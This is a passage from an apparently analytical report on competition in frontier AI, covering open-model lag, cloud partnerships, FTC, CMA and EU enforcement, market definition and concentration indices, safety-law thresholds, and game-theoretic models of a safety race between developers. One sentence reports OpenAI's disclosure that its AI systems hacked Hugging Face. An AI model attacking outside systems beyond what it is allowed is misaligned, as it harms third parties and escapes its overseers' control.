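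Goldstein and Salib say that open models lag by six months and that open developers "consistently" achieve this. For at least one period, the lag was longer. The best open model in the 2024 table, from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 78.8, so no open model in the table had caught up with GPT-4 eleven months after its release. The lag then seems to have shortened. In late 2024, DeepSeek published V3, an open model that was far better than GPT-4 and only slightly behind OpenAI's best at the time.

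DeepSeek's V3 cost just over $5 million to train, about a twentieth of GPT-4's cost. Critics have pointed out that this figure leaves out the research that made V3 possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 leaves out similar costs, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million.

In one comparison, the price of a million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) fell from $10 for OpenAI's o3 to $1.25 for its successor, GPT-5, in the eight months up to August 2025, halving every 2.7 months. On the OECD's broader, quality-adjusted index, prices halved only about once a year. The OECD figure is the better guide to the market because it does not depend on two models from one company. A price per token can also mislead if the newer model uses more tokens to finish the same task.

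Falling prices can be a sign of healthy competition, but companies that are losing money may also be selling below cost to win a market they hope to dominate later. The figures are consistent with either explanation, though they show that no developer had secured a monopoly by 2026.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. If frontier spending triples each year while the cost of matching an old model halves every eight months, a company that stays a year behind needs only about a ninth of the leader's budget. Vipra and Korinek, who argue that few companies can afford the frontier, and Goldstein and Salib, who argue that many can afford to follow it, can then both be right. They still disagree about how many customers will accept a model a year behind the frontier. Followers put little limit on what the leaders can charge customers who won't.

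### Partnerships between developers and cloud companies

Competition authorities have put more effort into examining the deals that tie developers to larger companies than into counting developers. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wanted to know whether the deals let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access" (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). The FTC used its power to study markets, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

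In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The deals gave the cloud companies shares of revenue and some rights to be consulted or to have exclusive use of the technology. They also required the developers to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. Staff warned that such terms could leave other developers short of computing power and engineers, make it harder for a developer to change clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their competitors. The report described possible harms, and the FTC did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law when it came out.

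The CMA first set out principles in a September 2023 report, which called for access to data and computing power, a mix of open and closed models, interoperability (products that work with one another) and fair dealing. By April 2024 it was more worried. It had found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and feared that these companies would use their control of inputs, and of the products through which people reach AI, to shape the market in their favour.

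It then examined five deals under merger law:

| Deal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | Outside merger law, May 2024 | Microsoft had not gained material influence over Mistral |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Cleared, September 2024 | Hiring the team counted as a merger but was unlikely to reduce competition substantially |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Outside merger law, September 2024 | The deal fell below the thresholds for turnover and share of supply |
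| Google and Anthropic | Outside merger law, November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside merger law, March 2025 | Microsoft had had influence since 2019 but had not moved from influence to control |

The CMA ruled on a deal's effect on competition only in the Inflection case. In the other four, it found that it lacked the power to review the deals as mergers, not that they were harmless. The Inflection decision also set a useful precedent by treating the deal as a merger even though Microsoft had hired nearly all the staff and licensed the technology without buying the company. The European Commission looked at the same deal but reached no decision because of limits on its jurisdiction, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026).

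The Commission had also considered whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was a merger, and concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control. That September it published a policy brief on generative AI, based partly on a call for evidence from the industry. The brief, which made no finding against any company, covered scarce chips, data and staff, the bundling of AI with established products, and partnerships that might escape merger review.

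On 23 July 2024, the Commission, the CMA, the FTC and the US Justice Department issued a joint statement raising much the same concerns. They feared that a few firms would control the inputs, that incumbents would extend their power into AI, and that partnerships would let large companies steer developers that might otherwise have competed with them. They favoured fair dealing, interoperability and choice. The statement gave them no new powers, and each authority remained free to decide its own cases.

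All these documents make a stronger case for possible harms than for harms that have already occurred. This is partly deliberate, because evidence of harm tends to arrive late and the authorities want to act before a market becomes too concentrated to repair. But it leaves them open to Goldstein and Salib's complaint that they are treating a fiercely competitive industry as a failing one.

### European enforcement in 2026

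The European Commission published draft merger guidelines on 30 April 2026, the first full revision in about two decades. They are partly meant to help European companies grow large enough to compete with American and Chinese ones. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, emphasised scale when she presented the draft, while its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, emphasised preventing "an accumulation of power that can be abused" (Cleary Gottlieb, 2026). ABC Color's *Bruselas "afina" la versión final de las normas que buscan impulsar campeones* (2026) reports that Ribera told the European Parliament on 1 December that the Commission would adopt the final version before the end of the year, probably within days.

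The two aims conflict less in AI than they might elsewhere. A merger between two European developers that are each too small to train a frontier model would reduce the number of companies, but it could add a competitor at the frontier, where there are fewest. If a leading American developer bought either one, the purchase would instead remove a potential frontier competitor.

The draft makes a similar distinction. Its "innovation shield" covers purchases of small innovative companies. The Commission is unlikely to object if, for example, two research projects overlap but at least three independent competitors remain. In start-up deals, the shield does not protect a buyer that is the largest firm in the market or a designated gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, according to The National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised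 Merger Guidelines* (2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are all gatekeepers. The Commission is evidently less concerned when at least three competitors remain, even though competition law may have no target number of firms.

On 3 September, the Commission adopted guidelines on how dominant companies may treat competitors. According to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026), dominance is unlikely below a 40 per cent market share, though a company's control of a group of linked products can also count. That control matters when companies bundle AI with phones, office software or messaging. In June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp while it investigates whether Meta abused its position.

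### American priorities and the FTC's AI inquiry

American officials have been more hesitant. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in April 2026 that he wanted the United States to be "a giant in the AI space globally" without companies colluding to get there (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). He was open to "creative solutions" but said the division's core mission was to promote competition and stop unlawful collaboration. When asked about reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying of their models, he said only that the division monitors such things.

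Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, has said that deals like Microsoft's with Inflection can remove a future competitor and should face review before they go ahead. By late November, US authorities had not acted against such a deal, according to Mayer Brown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported in September that Ferguson had also questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

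On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC enforces both competition and consumer protection law, and this is a consumer protection case. A senior official told ABC News that the agency was looking at unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) also distinguishes the investigation from the FTC's study of cloud partnerships, which covered two of the same companies in 2024.

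The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI systems had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. About two weeks after confirming the investigation, the FTC sent both companies legal demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported, citing Axios. None of the reported demands concerns market power. The documents could still contain something relevant to competition, and the FTC had not said by then whether any company had broken the law.

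The legal basis could affect the result. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. Hugging Face was the victim of an attack rather than a customer who received a bad answer, so the FTC may have to explain how such an incident injures consumers. A company could also argue that releasing a model early benefited competition, and the FTC would have to weigh any such benefit against the injury.

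### Safety as a form of quality

Competition authorities have mostly left AI safety to others. When the CMA opened its review of foundation models in 2023, it acknowledged that AI raised safety and security questions but said that government and other regulators were considering many of them. Staff from the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, not its competition bureau, led the agency's 2025 study of how chatbots affect children. The CMA's 2026 guidance on AI agents, which makes companies fully responsible for what their agents do, is also about consumer law.

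Competition authorities can consider safety as part of quality. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Draft Merger Guidelines* reports that the draft defines market power to include the ability to reduce quality, choice, innovation, "privacy, sustainability or resilience" below competitive levels. The list doesn't mention safety, but if a merged developer could cut its testing because dissatisfied customers had no alternative, the Commission could treat that as a loss of quality. The danger to people who were never customers would still be hard to take into account.

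Under the September guidelines on dominance, a dominant company's breach of other laws, such as data protection rules, can also count against it if the breach affects price, choice, quality or innovation, according to Bernitsas' *European Commission Adopts Its First Guidelines On Exclusionary Abuse Of Dominance* (2026). This might apply to a dominant developer that skipped tests required by the AI Act to release a model sooner. The Commission would still have to show that the conduct could exclude competitors, so an unsafe release that left them unharmed would not be enough.

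Competition policy and the safety argument conflict most directly over delay. AI Impacts favours mergers to give a cautious developer more time, but the Commission's draft treats delays to the merging companies' overlapping research projects, and slower innovation across the industry, as harms that could justify blocking a merger. The companies could reply that slower development is safer, and the draft invites them to present evidence of benefits. They would have to show that the merger was necessary for the added safety and that the added safety outweighed the harm to competition. A promise to be careful would probably not be enough, because the merged company could break it once the deal was done.

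## How competition law defines a market and how safety law defines the frontier

A competition authority must decide which companies compete with each other before it can object that a merger leaves too few competitors. It does this by defining the relevant market, the set of products and places within which it measures market power. Safety laws similarly use a threshold to separate frontier developers from everyone else. Lawmakers chose those thresholds to address different concerns, so a company can have great market power without counting as a frontier developer, or the reverse.

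### The hypothetical-monopolist test

Economists usually define a relevant market with a thought experiment. They take a narrow group of products, such as paid chatbot subscriptions, and ask whether a single firm selling all of them would make more money by raising the price slightly, usually by 5 per cent, for about a year. If too many customers would leave for the increase to be profitable, the group is too narrow. The economists then add the products those customers would switch to and repeat the test. The market is the first group for which the increase would be profitable.

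Suppose a monopolist charges $20 a month for a subscription, spends $8 serving each customer, and has 1,000 customers. It earns $12 from each, or $12,000 in all. At $21 it would earn $13 from each, so it would need at least 924 customers to increase its profit and could lose up to 76. In general, the largest share of customers a firm can lose without reducing its profit is x/(x + m), where x is the percentage price rise and m is the profit margin as a percentage of the old price. Here that is 5/(5 + 60), or 7.7 per cent.

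Many people pay nothing for their chatbot, so a test based on a 5 per cent price rise doesn't work for them. The 2023 US merger guidelines deal with this by widening the test to cover a small worsening of other terms, as ProMarket explains. A monopolist might allow fewer free questions a day or show more advertising. This approach is sensible, but there is no agreed way to measure a 5 per cent fall in the quality of an answer.

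The test also works poorly when companies sell below cost. If each $20 subscription costs $25 to serve, losing customers saves money, so almost any price rise is profitable. An economist who applied the test mechanically would then stop at the first group of products they tried, however narrow.

Quality also changes too fast for the test. On the OECD's quality-adjusted index, the price of language models halves about once a year. A monopolist that held its price steady for a year would be charging roughly double what its customers would otherwise have paid, without raising its list price.

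Authorities therefore rarely rely on the test alone. According to the National Law Review, the US agencies also look at direct evidence that the merging companies compete and at practical signs of a market. Defining the market does not settle a case either. Business Law Today's *Progression and Retrogression in Antitrust Scrutiny under the Merger Guidelines* notes that under the 1982 and 1984 guidelines, easy entry by newcomers could outweigh even significant expected harm.

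### The same four firms in a narrow and a wide market

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares, so it depends heavily on how the authority defines the market. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Now suppose that customers would readily switch to products from twenty other firms, and that these products belong in the market too. The original four firms hold 24, 18, 12 and 6 per cent of the wider market, and the others hold 2 per cent each. The squared shares of the four add up to 576 + 324 + 144 + 36 = 1,080, and those of the twenty add up to 20 × 4 = 80. The total is 1,160, even though no firm has gained or lost a customer.

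Under the 2023 guidelines, the US agencies presume that a merger of competitors is unlawful if it raises the concentration index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. According to JD Supra, the presumption also applies if the merged firm's share exceeds 30 per cent and the index rises by more than 100 points. The 2010 guidelines required an index above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) notes that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, kept the stricter 2023 guidelines partly because rewriting guidelines is slow and expensive.

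A merger of firms with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab. If the two smallest of the four merge, the index in the narrow market rises by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400, and the agencies presume harm. In the wide market, the same merger raises the index by 2 × 12 × 6 = 144, to only 1,304, and the merged firm has an 18 per cent share, so the agencies do not presume harm. Lawyers on both sides therefore have good reason to argue about how the market is defined.

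The presumption has limited force because the companies can rebut it with evidence and the guidelines do not bind judges. The Congressional Research Service was unsure whether courts would give market structure as much weight as the agencies did.

### AI markets in real cases

*Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), contains the most careful attempt to define an AI market. The CMA considered separate global markets for consumer chatbots and foundation models. Chatbots are built on foundation models, but a developer has to tune a model, add safeguards and refine it before ordinary people can use it. Few consumers would do that work themselves, so they can't substitute a bare model for a chatbot. The CMA left the exact market boundaries open because it found no competition problem under any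 plausible definition.

The Competition and Markets Authority also had trouble measuring market shares. Its best data were British visits to the websites of 14 chatbots that Microsoft had selected. Microsoft objected that web visits leave out phone apps and assistants built into other software, and that a market for chatbots was artificial. The authority accepted that fixed shares were unlikely to capture a market in which competitors kept launching new products, so it used the figures as a rough guide to size.

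In February 2024, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection together had between 60 and 70 per cent of the visits. The officials counted ChatGPT with Microsoft's products because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of the 14, with a share below 5 per cent. Even a tiny share could have mattered under the American presumption. If Microsoft and OpenAI had 65 per cent and Pi had 1 per cent, the deal would have added 2 × 65 × 1 = 130 points and left the merged group far above 30 per cent. The British officials looked instead at whether Pi was a competitive threat, and found better evidence than the shares. Competitors barely knew Pi, Microsoft's internal documents hardly mentioned it, and potential business customers saw nothing special in Inflection's model.

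American judges have come close to defining an AI market in the Google search case but have not yet had to. In August 2024, a federal court held that Google had unlawfully monopolised general search services and the text advertisements sold alongside them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. By the time Judge Amit Mehta ruled on remedies in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), chatbots had become a possible threat to Google's search business. He kept the definitions of the two search markets but extended the remedies to generative AI.

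The evidence on whether people treat chatbots as a substitute for search was mixed. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's AI-written summaries had increased its American searches by 1.5 to 2 per cent. People still used search engines to find a particular website or to shop, and used chatbots for writing and code.

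Google argued that generative AI lay outside the relevant markets and so should be outside the remedies. The court disagreed because Google could otherwise use its power in search to win the generative AI business too. The government wanted the definition of AI products to cover anything that used generative AI, which would have included features of Google Photos and Gmail. In the December 2025 opinion on the final judgment in *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia limited the definition to products whose main function is answering requests for information on a wide variety of topics. A product that only writes code falls outside it, however capable its model is.

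Mehta also recorded OpenAI's calculation that it had about 85 per cent of the US market in December 2024, with Google's Gemini at 7 per cent and Claude at 3 per cent. Those shares imply an index of about 7,300. He also recorded Google's estimates that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta's assistant more than 200 million and Gemini about 140 million, with three others well behind. If those six were the whole market, the index would be about 5,250. Yet he found the field "highly competitive", with many newcomers and constant changes in who had the best product. The supply-chain study scored the use of models at about 1,150, which would put the industry well below the American threshold. Anyone who argues from the premise that "the AI market is concentrated" therefore needs to specify which measure they mean.

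Elon Musk's companies xAI and X sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025 over the deal that built ChatGPT into the iPhone. Their complaint proposed a market for generative AI chatbots and alleged that ChatGPT had at least 80 per cent of it. The judge refused to dismiss the case at the outset. At that stage, a court decides only whether the claims are plausible if the alleged facts are true, so his decision did not establish that this market exists.

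Goldstein and Salib define the market in yet another way, to include general-purpose models at every level of capability. A court might or might not agree that fast followers belong in the same market as the leading developers.

### Where safety laws draw the line

Safety laws mostly avoid defining a market because they count computing power rather than customers. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria that include its number of users. Counting reach in the EU brings the Act a little closer to competition law.

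California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains a model above that threshold, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The heaviest duties apply only to a large frontier developer, defined as one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally used a test based on computing costs, but lawmakers later changed it to one close to California's revenue test.

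Under the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), US officials run classified tests of a model's ability in cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under the order's terms, this part does not authorize compulsory licensing.

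Legislators use computing power as a proxy for capability, largely because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. But the relationship between the two changes over time. If the cost of training a model of given ability halves every eight months, as in the Epoch AI estimate that Goldstein and Salib cite, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. If the savings come from better methods and not cheaper chips, a developer could by then match a model at California's threshold with only enough computing power to reach the EU's.

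Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to bear the burden of compliance, but a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up with a hundred customers and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations may pose the same risk as a large company with the same model, though California places fewer duties on the start-up. The case for placing fewer duties on small companies is about cost and fairness to newcomers, not safety.

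The executive order comes closest to measuring the danger itself, but it covers only one kind of danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as part of a wider move in federal policy from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. Outsiders also cannot check how officials apply the threshold. The administration finalised its framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had not published it. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

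A company needs to know whether the rules apply to it, even if it never sees the tests. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it might reasonably want to keep private. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls on encryption long used a public measure, key length in bits, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. She suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability alongside the secret tests. This seems right, and the government would give up very little secrecy.

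### Five hard cases

A powerful model that its developer uses only in-house has no customers and therefore no market share. An authority reviewing a merger could still count it as future competition. The Competition and Markets Authority can object to the loss of a development effort without showing that the product would have succeeded. California's law applies to a large enough model once training begins, and large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's duties for models mostly begin when the developer puts the model on the market. Under the executive order, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, but the 30 days of access are tied to a planned release.

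A free open-weight model earns nothing directly, so measuring a market by revenue leaves it out, even if it keeps everyone else's prices down. Counting website visits also leaves it out when people run it on their own machines. Neither computing threshold has an exception for open weights. The EU excuses open models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. The American framework may have a larger gap, because it is voluntary and, according to Politico's sources as relayed by Semafor, covers only top-tier products from US developers, which would exclude a strong Chinese open model.

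The search company DuckDuckGo offers a chat service that lets people use ChatGPT, Claude or Meta's AI. Mehta listed DuckDuckGo among the companies in generative AI, and a competition authority could reasonably count it as a seller of chatbots. It is not a frontier developer under California's law because it has not trained a frontier model. The EU may impose other duties on its chat service, but the duties for developers of the most capable models would fall on its suppliers.

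Distillation trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. If customers find the small model good enough, it belongs in the same market as the original and may be its toughest competitor on price. It can also easily stay below the computing thresholds. By the usual rules of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (a number inside the model) for each token, and generating an answer takes two. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10²³ operations. Generating one trillion of those tokens with a trillion-parameter model takes another 2 × 10²⁴. Even if regulators count the operations used to generate the answers, the total is about a quarter of the EU threshold.

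The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this problem by covering models distilled from a frontier model if their computing cost exceeded $5 million. A test of ability would also solve it in principle, since it would cover a small model that was good enough at hacking. But Politico's sources said that the federal framework exempts lower-cost AI software, which would likely include distilled models.

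Drug companies that buy a model for designing proteins cannot replace it with a general chatbot, so it probably belongs in a small market of its own. The California and EU definitions of the frontier both require generality as well as computing power, and the federal benchmark tests only cyber skills. A specialised biology model could therefore help someone design a dangerous pathogen without meeting any of these definitions. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later rescinded, had a separate and much lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

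| | Competition law | EU AI Act, systemic risk | California's SB 53 | US Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In-house model** | No share, but possible future competition | Mostly not before it reaches the market | Yes, above 10²⁶ | Only if the developer volunteers it |
| **Free open-weight model** | Yes, if customers see it as a substitute | Yes, above 10²⁵ | Yes, above 10²⁶ | Reportedly only top-tier US models |
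| **Distributor** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Distilled model** | Yes, if customers see it as a substitute | Usually not | Usually not | Possible on ability, but reportedly not if low-cost |
| **Biology model** | Yes, probably in its own market | Probably not | No | No, unless it has strong cyber skills |

### More sellers without more developers

A merger can be harmless to competition and still matter for safety. Inflection said in 2023 that it had used about 10²⁵ operations to train its Inflection-2 model, roughly the amount at which the EU now presumes systemic risk. When Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, the number of independent companies working at that scale fell by about one. That was a small gain for people who want few developers and a small loss for those who want many independent teams checking one another. The competition case was mostly about how many people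 used Inflection's chatbot, Pi, which made no difference to either effect.

Suppose two companies with 30 and 20 per cent of the market for legal assistants merge, and both rent their models from OpenAI. The merger adds 1,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration and may well raise prices for law firms. But the number of frontier developers stays the same, so a safety regulator would have little reason to take an interest.

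More generally, counting sellers can hide their dependence on a few suppliers. Suppose the twenty small firms in the market with an index of 1,160 sell applications, and all rent their models from the four large firms in proportion to the large firms' sizes. The market looks unconcentrated when measured by its 24 sellers, but when measured by whose model produces the answers, the shares are again 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the index is 3,000. A competition authority might welcome the twenty extra sellers because they can compete on service, design and price, but they all still depend on four suppliers.

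If the Google remedies work, Americans may have more places to ask a question, but the number of companies training frontier models could stay the same. To qualify for Google's search data, a company must show that it plans to compete in or with Google's search markets, meet data-security standards and not pose a risk to national security. It does not have to train a model. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia named Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as companies that should have no trouble with the yearly renewal.

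## How rivalry can lower spending on safety: models of a development race

An extra company that trains its own frontier models, unlike one that resells someone else's, might push its competitors to take less care. Writers on AI safety call this a race to the bottom. Each developer cuts its precautions for fear that a competitor will finish first, and they all end up less safe than any of them wanted. Game theorists have modeled this race mathematically. Their models show which assumptions the conclusion depends on, though not how real companies behave. The number of companies is only one of those assumptions.

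### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions then affect the risk. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

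A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it receives 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company could have a high e without any ill feeling towards its rivals if it expected to go bankrupt after coming second.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest team has a capability of 0.8 and the next 0.6, and e = 1. If both start with complete safety, the stronger team wins with a score of −0.20 against −0.40. But the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to 0.79, for a score of −0.19. The stronger team then regains the lead by cutting its safety to 0.98. The cuts continue until the second team's safety reaches zero. By then the stronger team's safety has fallen to 0.2, and the chance of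 a disaster is 80 per cent.

The general result follows from the second team's choice. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to drop its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worth the risk when

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

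The leader chooses as much safety as it can without inviting a challenge, which is s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

To find the average risk, Armstrong and his co-authors draw each team's capability at random from a range, say 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The n random points divide the range into n + 1 gaps of the same average length, so the average lead is 1/(n + 1). With e = 1, average safety equals the average lead, so it falls from 1/3 with two teams to 1/6 with five, and the chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 per cent.

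Every team would be better off if all of them could make a binding commitment to be careful. Before two teams learn their capabilities, each has a half chance of winning a race that ends well a third of the time, so its expected payoff is 1/6. If both were bound to complete safety, the stronger team would still win, and each team's expected payoff would be 1/2. But a team that is careful on its own loses the race. The model therefore formalizes the race to the bottom without assuming that any team is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

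### When more teams do not raise the risk

The result depends on what the teams know and on how much they gain by skimping on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gains little by skimping when µ, the top of the range of capabilities, is large, because differences in skill then mostly decide the race.

If each team knows only its own capability, and µ is large enough, extra teams make the race safer. With e = 1 and µ = 10, the paper's formulas give a 1.3 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks with safety in this version, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. At µ = 4, however, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 8 to 33 per cent.

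If the teams know one another's capabilities, adding teams raises the risk even at µ = 10, from about 10 per cent with two teams to 22 per cent with five. In a third version, no team knows any capability, including its own, and safety is µ/(en), capped at 1. By this formula, extra teams increase the danger only once n exceeds µ/e, although the paper says they always do. With µ = 10 and e = 1, ten teams could race without risk.

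Frontier developers publish test scores and can use one another's products, so their race is probably closest to the version with shared knowledge, where more teams mean more danger. But they keep unreleased models secret, and nobody knows what µ would be for them.

In most of these comparisons, the chance of disaster rises when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, it is 50 per cent if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and 67 per cent if both teams know both. If the trailing team can see how far behind it is, it knows how much safety it must give up to win. This seems to count against transparency, but the result depends on each team choosing once, with no chance to respond to the others later.

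### Two firms that can slow down

Real developers watch one another for years and can change speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two such firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or public preparedness, advances by itself at a fixed speed g, more slowly than a racing firm.

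A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and then it can happen at any time. The rate at which disasters arrive usually rises, and never falls, as capability moves further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm was ahead.

Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability, A₁, at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's, A₂, at a rate β, so its profit is exp(αA₁ − βA₂). Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. The firms discount future profits at a rate r.

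In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. If both firms start at the threshold and race forever, their profits grow at α − β a year, and each firm is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times its current annual profit. If both pace, staying exactly at the threshold, there is no hazard but profits grow at only g(α − β) a year, and each firm is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current annual profit.

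With r = 0.10, α − β = 0.05 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 1/0.075, or 13.3 years of current profit, and racing is worth 1/(0.05 + λ). Pacing is therefore worth more only if λ is above 0.025, roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of disaster a year. At 1 per cent a year, racing is worth 16.7 years of profit, so both firms would rather race. At 5 per cent, racing is worth 10 years of profit, which is less than pacing.

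### Whether pacing lasts

That calculation compares two outcomes that the firms might choose jointly, but it doesn't show whether either firm would stick to the choice. To find out, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the two capabilities and the safety threshold.

They summarise the danger in one number, the effective hazard. It is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the real hazard, which may be rising. Two scenarios with different risk curves can have the same effective hazard, and firms in both then face the same choice between racing and pacing. If the real hazard is constant, the effective hazard is λ.

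The table below shows how the cases then divide between racing and pacing. The last column uses α = 0.09, β = 0.04 and, as before, g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium | In the example, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 2.5% |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 2.5% to 4.5% |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 4.5% |

When the hazard is low, permanent pacing breaks down because either firm can race and get at least the value of a joint race, whatever the other does. The lower cutoff is therefore the same 2.5 per cent at which joint pacing and joint racing are worth the same. Above the upper cutoff, permanent racing breaks down because a leader gains from spending a while at the threshold, even if its rival never slows. The safe interval is worth more than the lead it gives up.

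Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing but may race anyway, because each has reason to hold back only if it expects its rival to do the same. In one worked example in this range, a leader that lets its rival catch up before racing again earns 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. That 1.5 per cent loss is small, but it is enough to deter the leader from slowing down alone.

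The size of the middle range depends on β, the closest thing in the model to rivalry. Suppose that α is 0.06 and β is 0.01, so that the firms barely hurt each other. The difference between α and β is still 0.05, and the values of racing and pacing are unchanged, but the upper cutoff falls from 4.5 to 3 per cent. At a hazard of 4 per cent, only the more rivalrous pair can get stuck in a permanent race. This comparison supports the safety argument more directly than a count of teams does, because both cases have two firms.

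At low hazards, the same model gives little support for tolerating concentration. If the effective hazard is 1 per cent, both firms gain from racing, and even if they could make a binding agreement, they would not slow down unless someone else insisted on it. The hazard counts only the profits that the firms would lose. The public, which would bear most of the damage, might want them to pace even when the hazard is 1 per cent or much lower. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms would pace more readily if they took social losses into account.

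Firms following the pacing strategy also race on if capability is already far above the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed to disaster in the meantime. Faster safety research helps by lowering the two cutoffs in the example, which fall to 1 and 1.8 per cent when g rises from 0.5 to 0.8. But g is fixed from outside the model, so firms can invest in safety only by delaying and cannot hire more safety researchers.

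### Hidden progress

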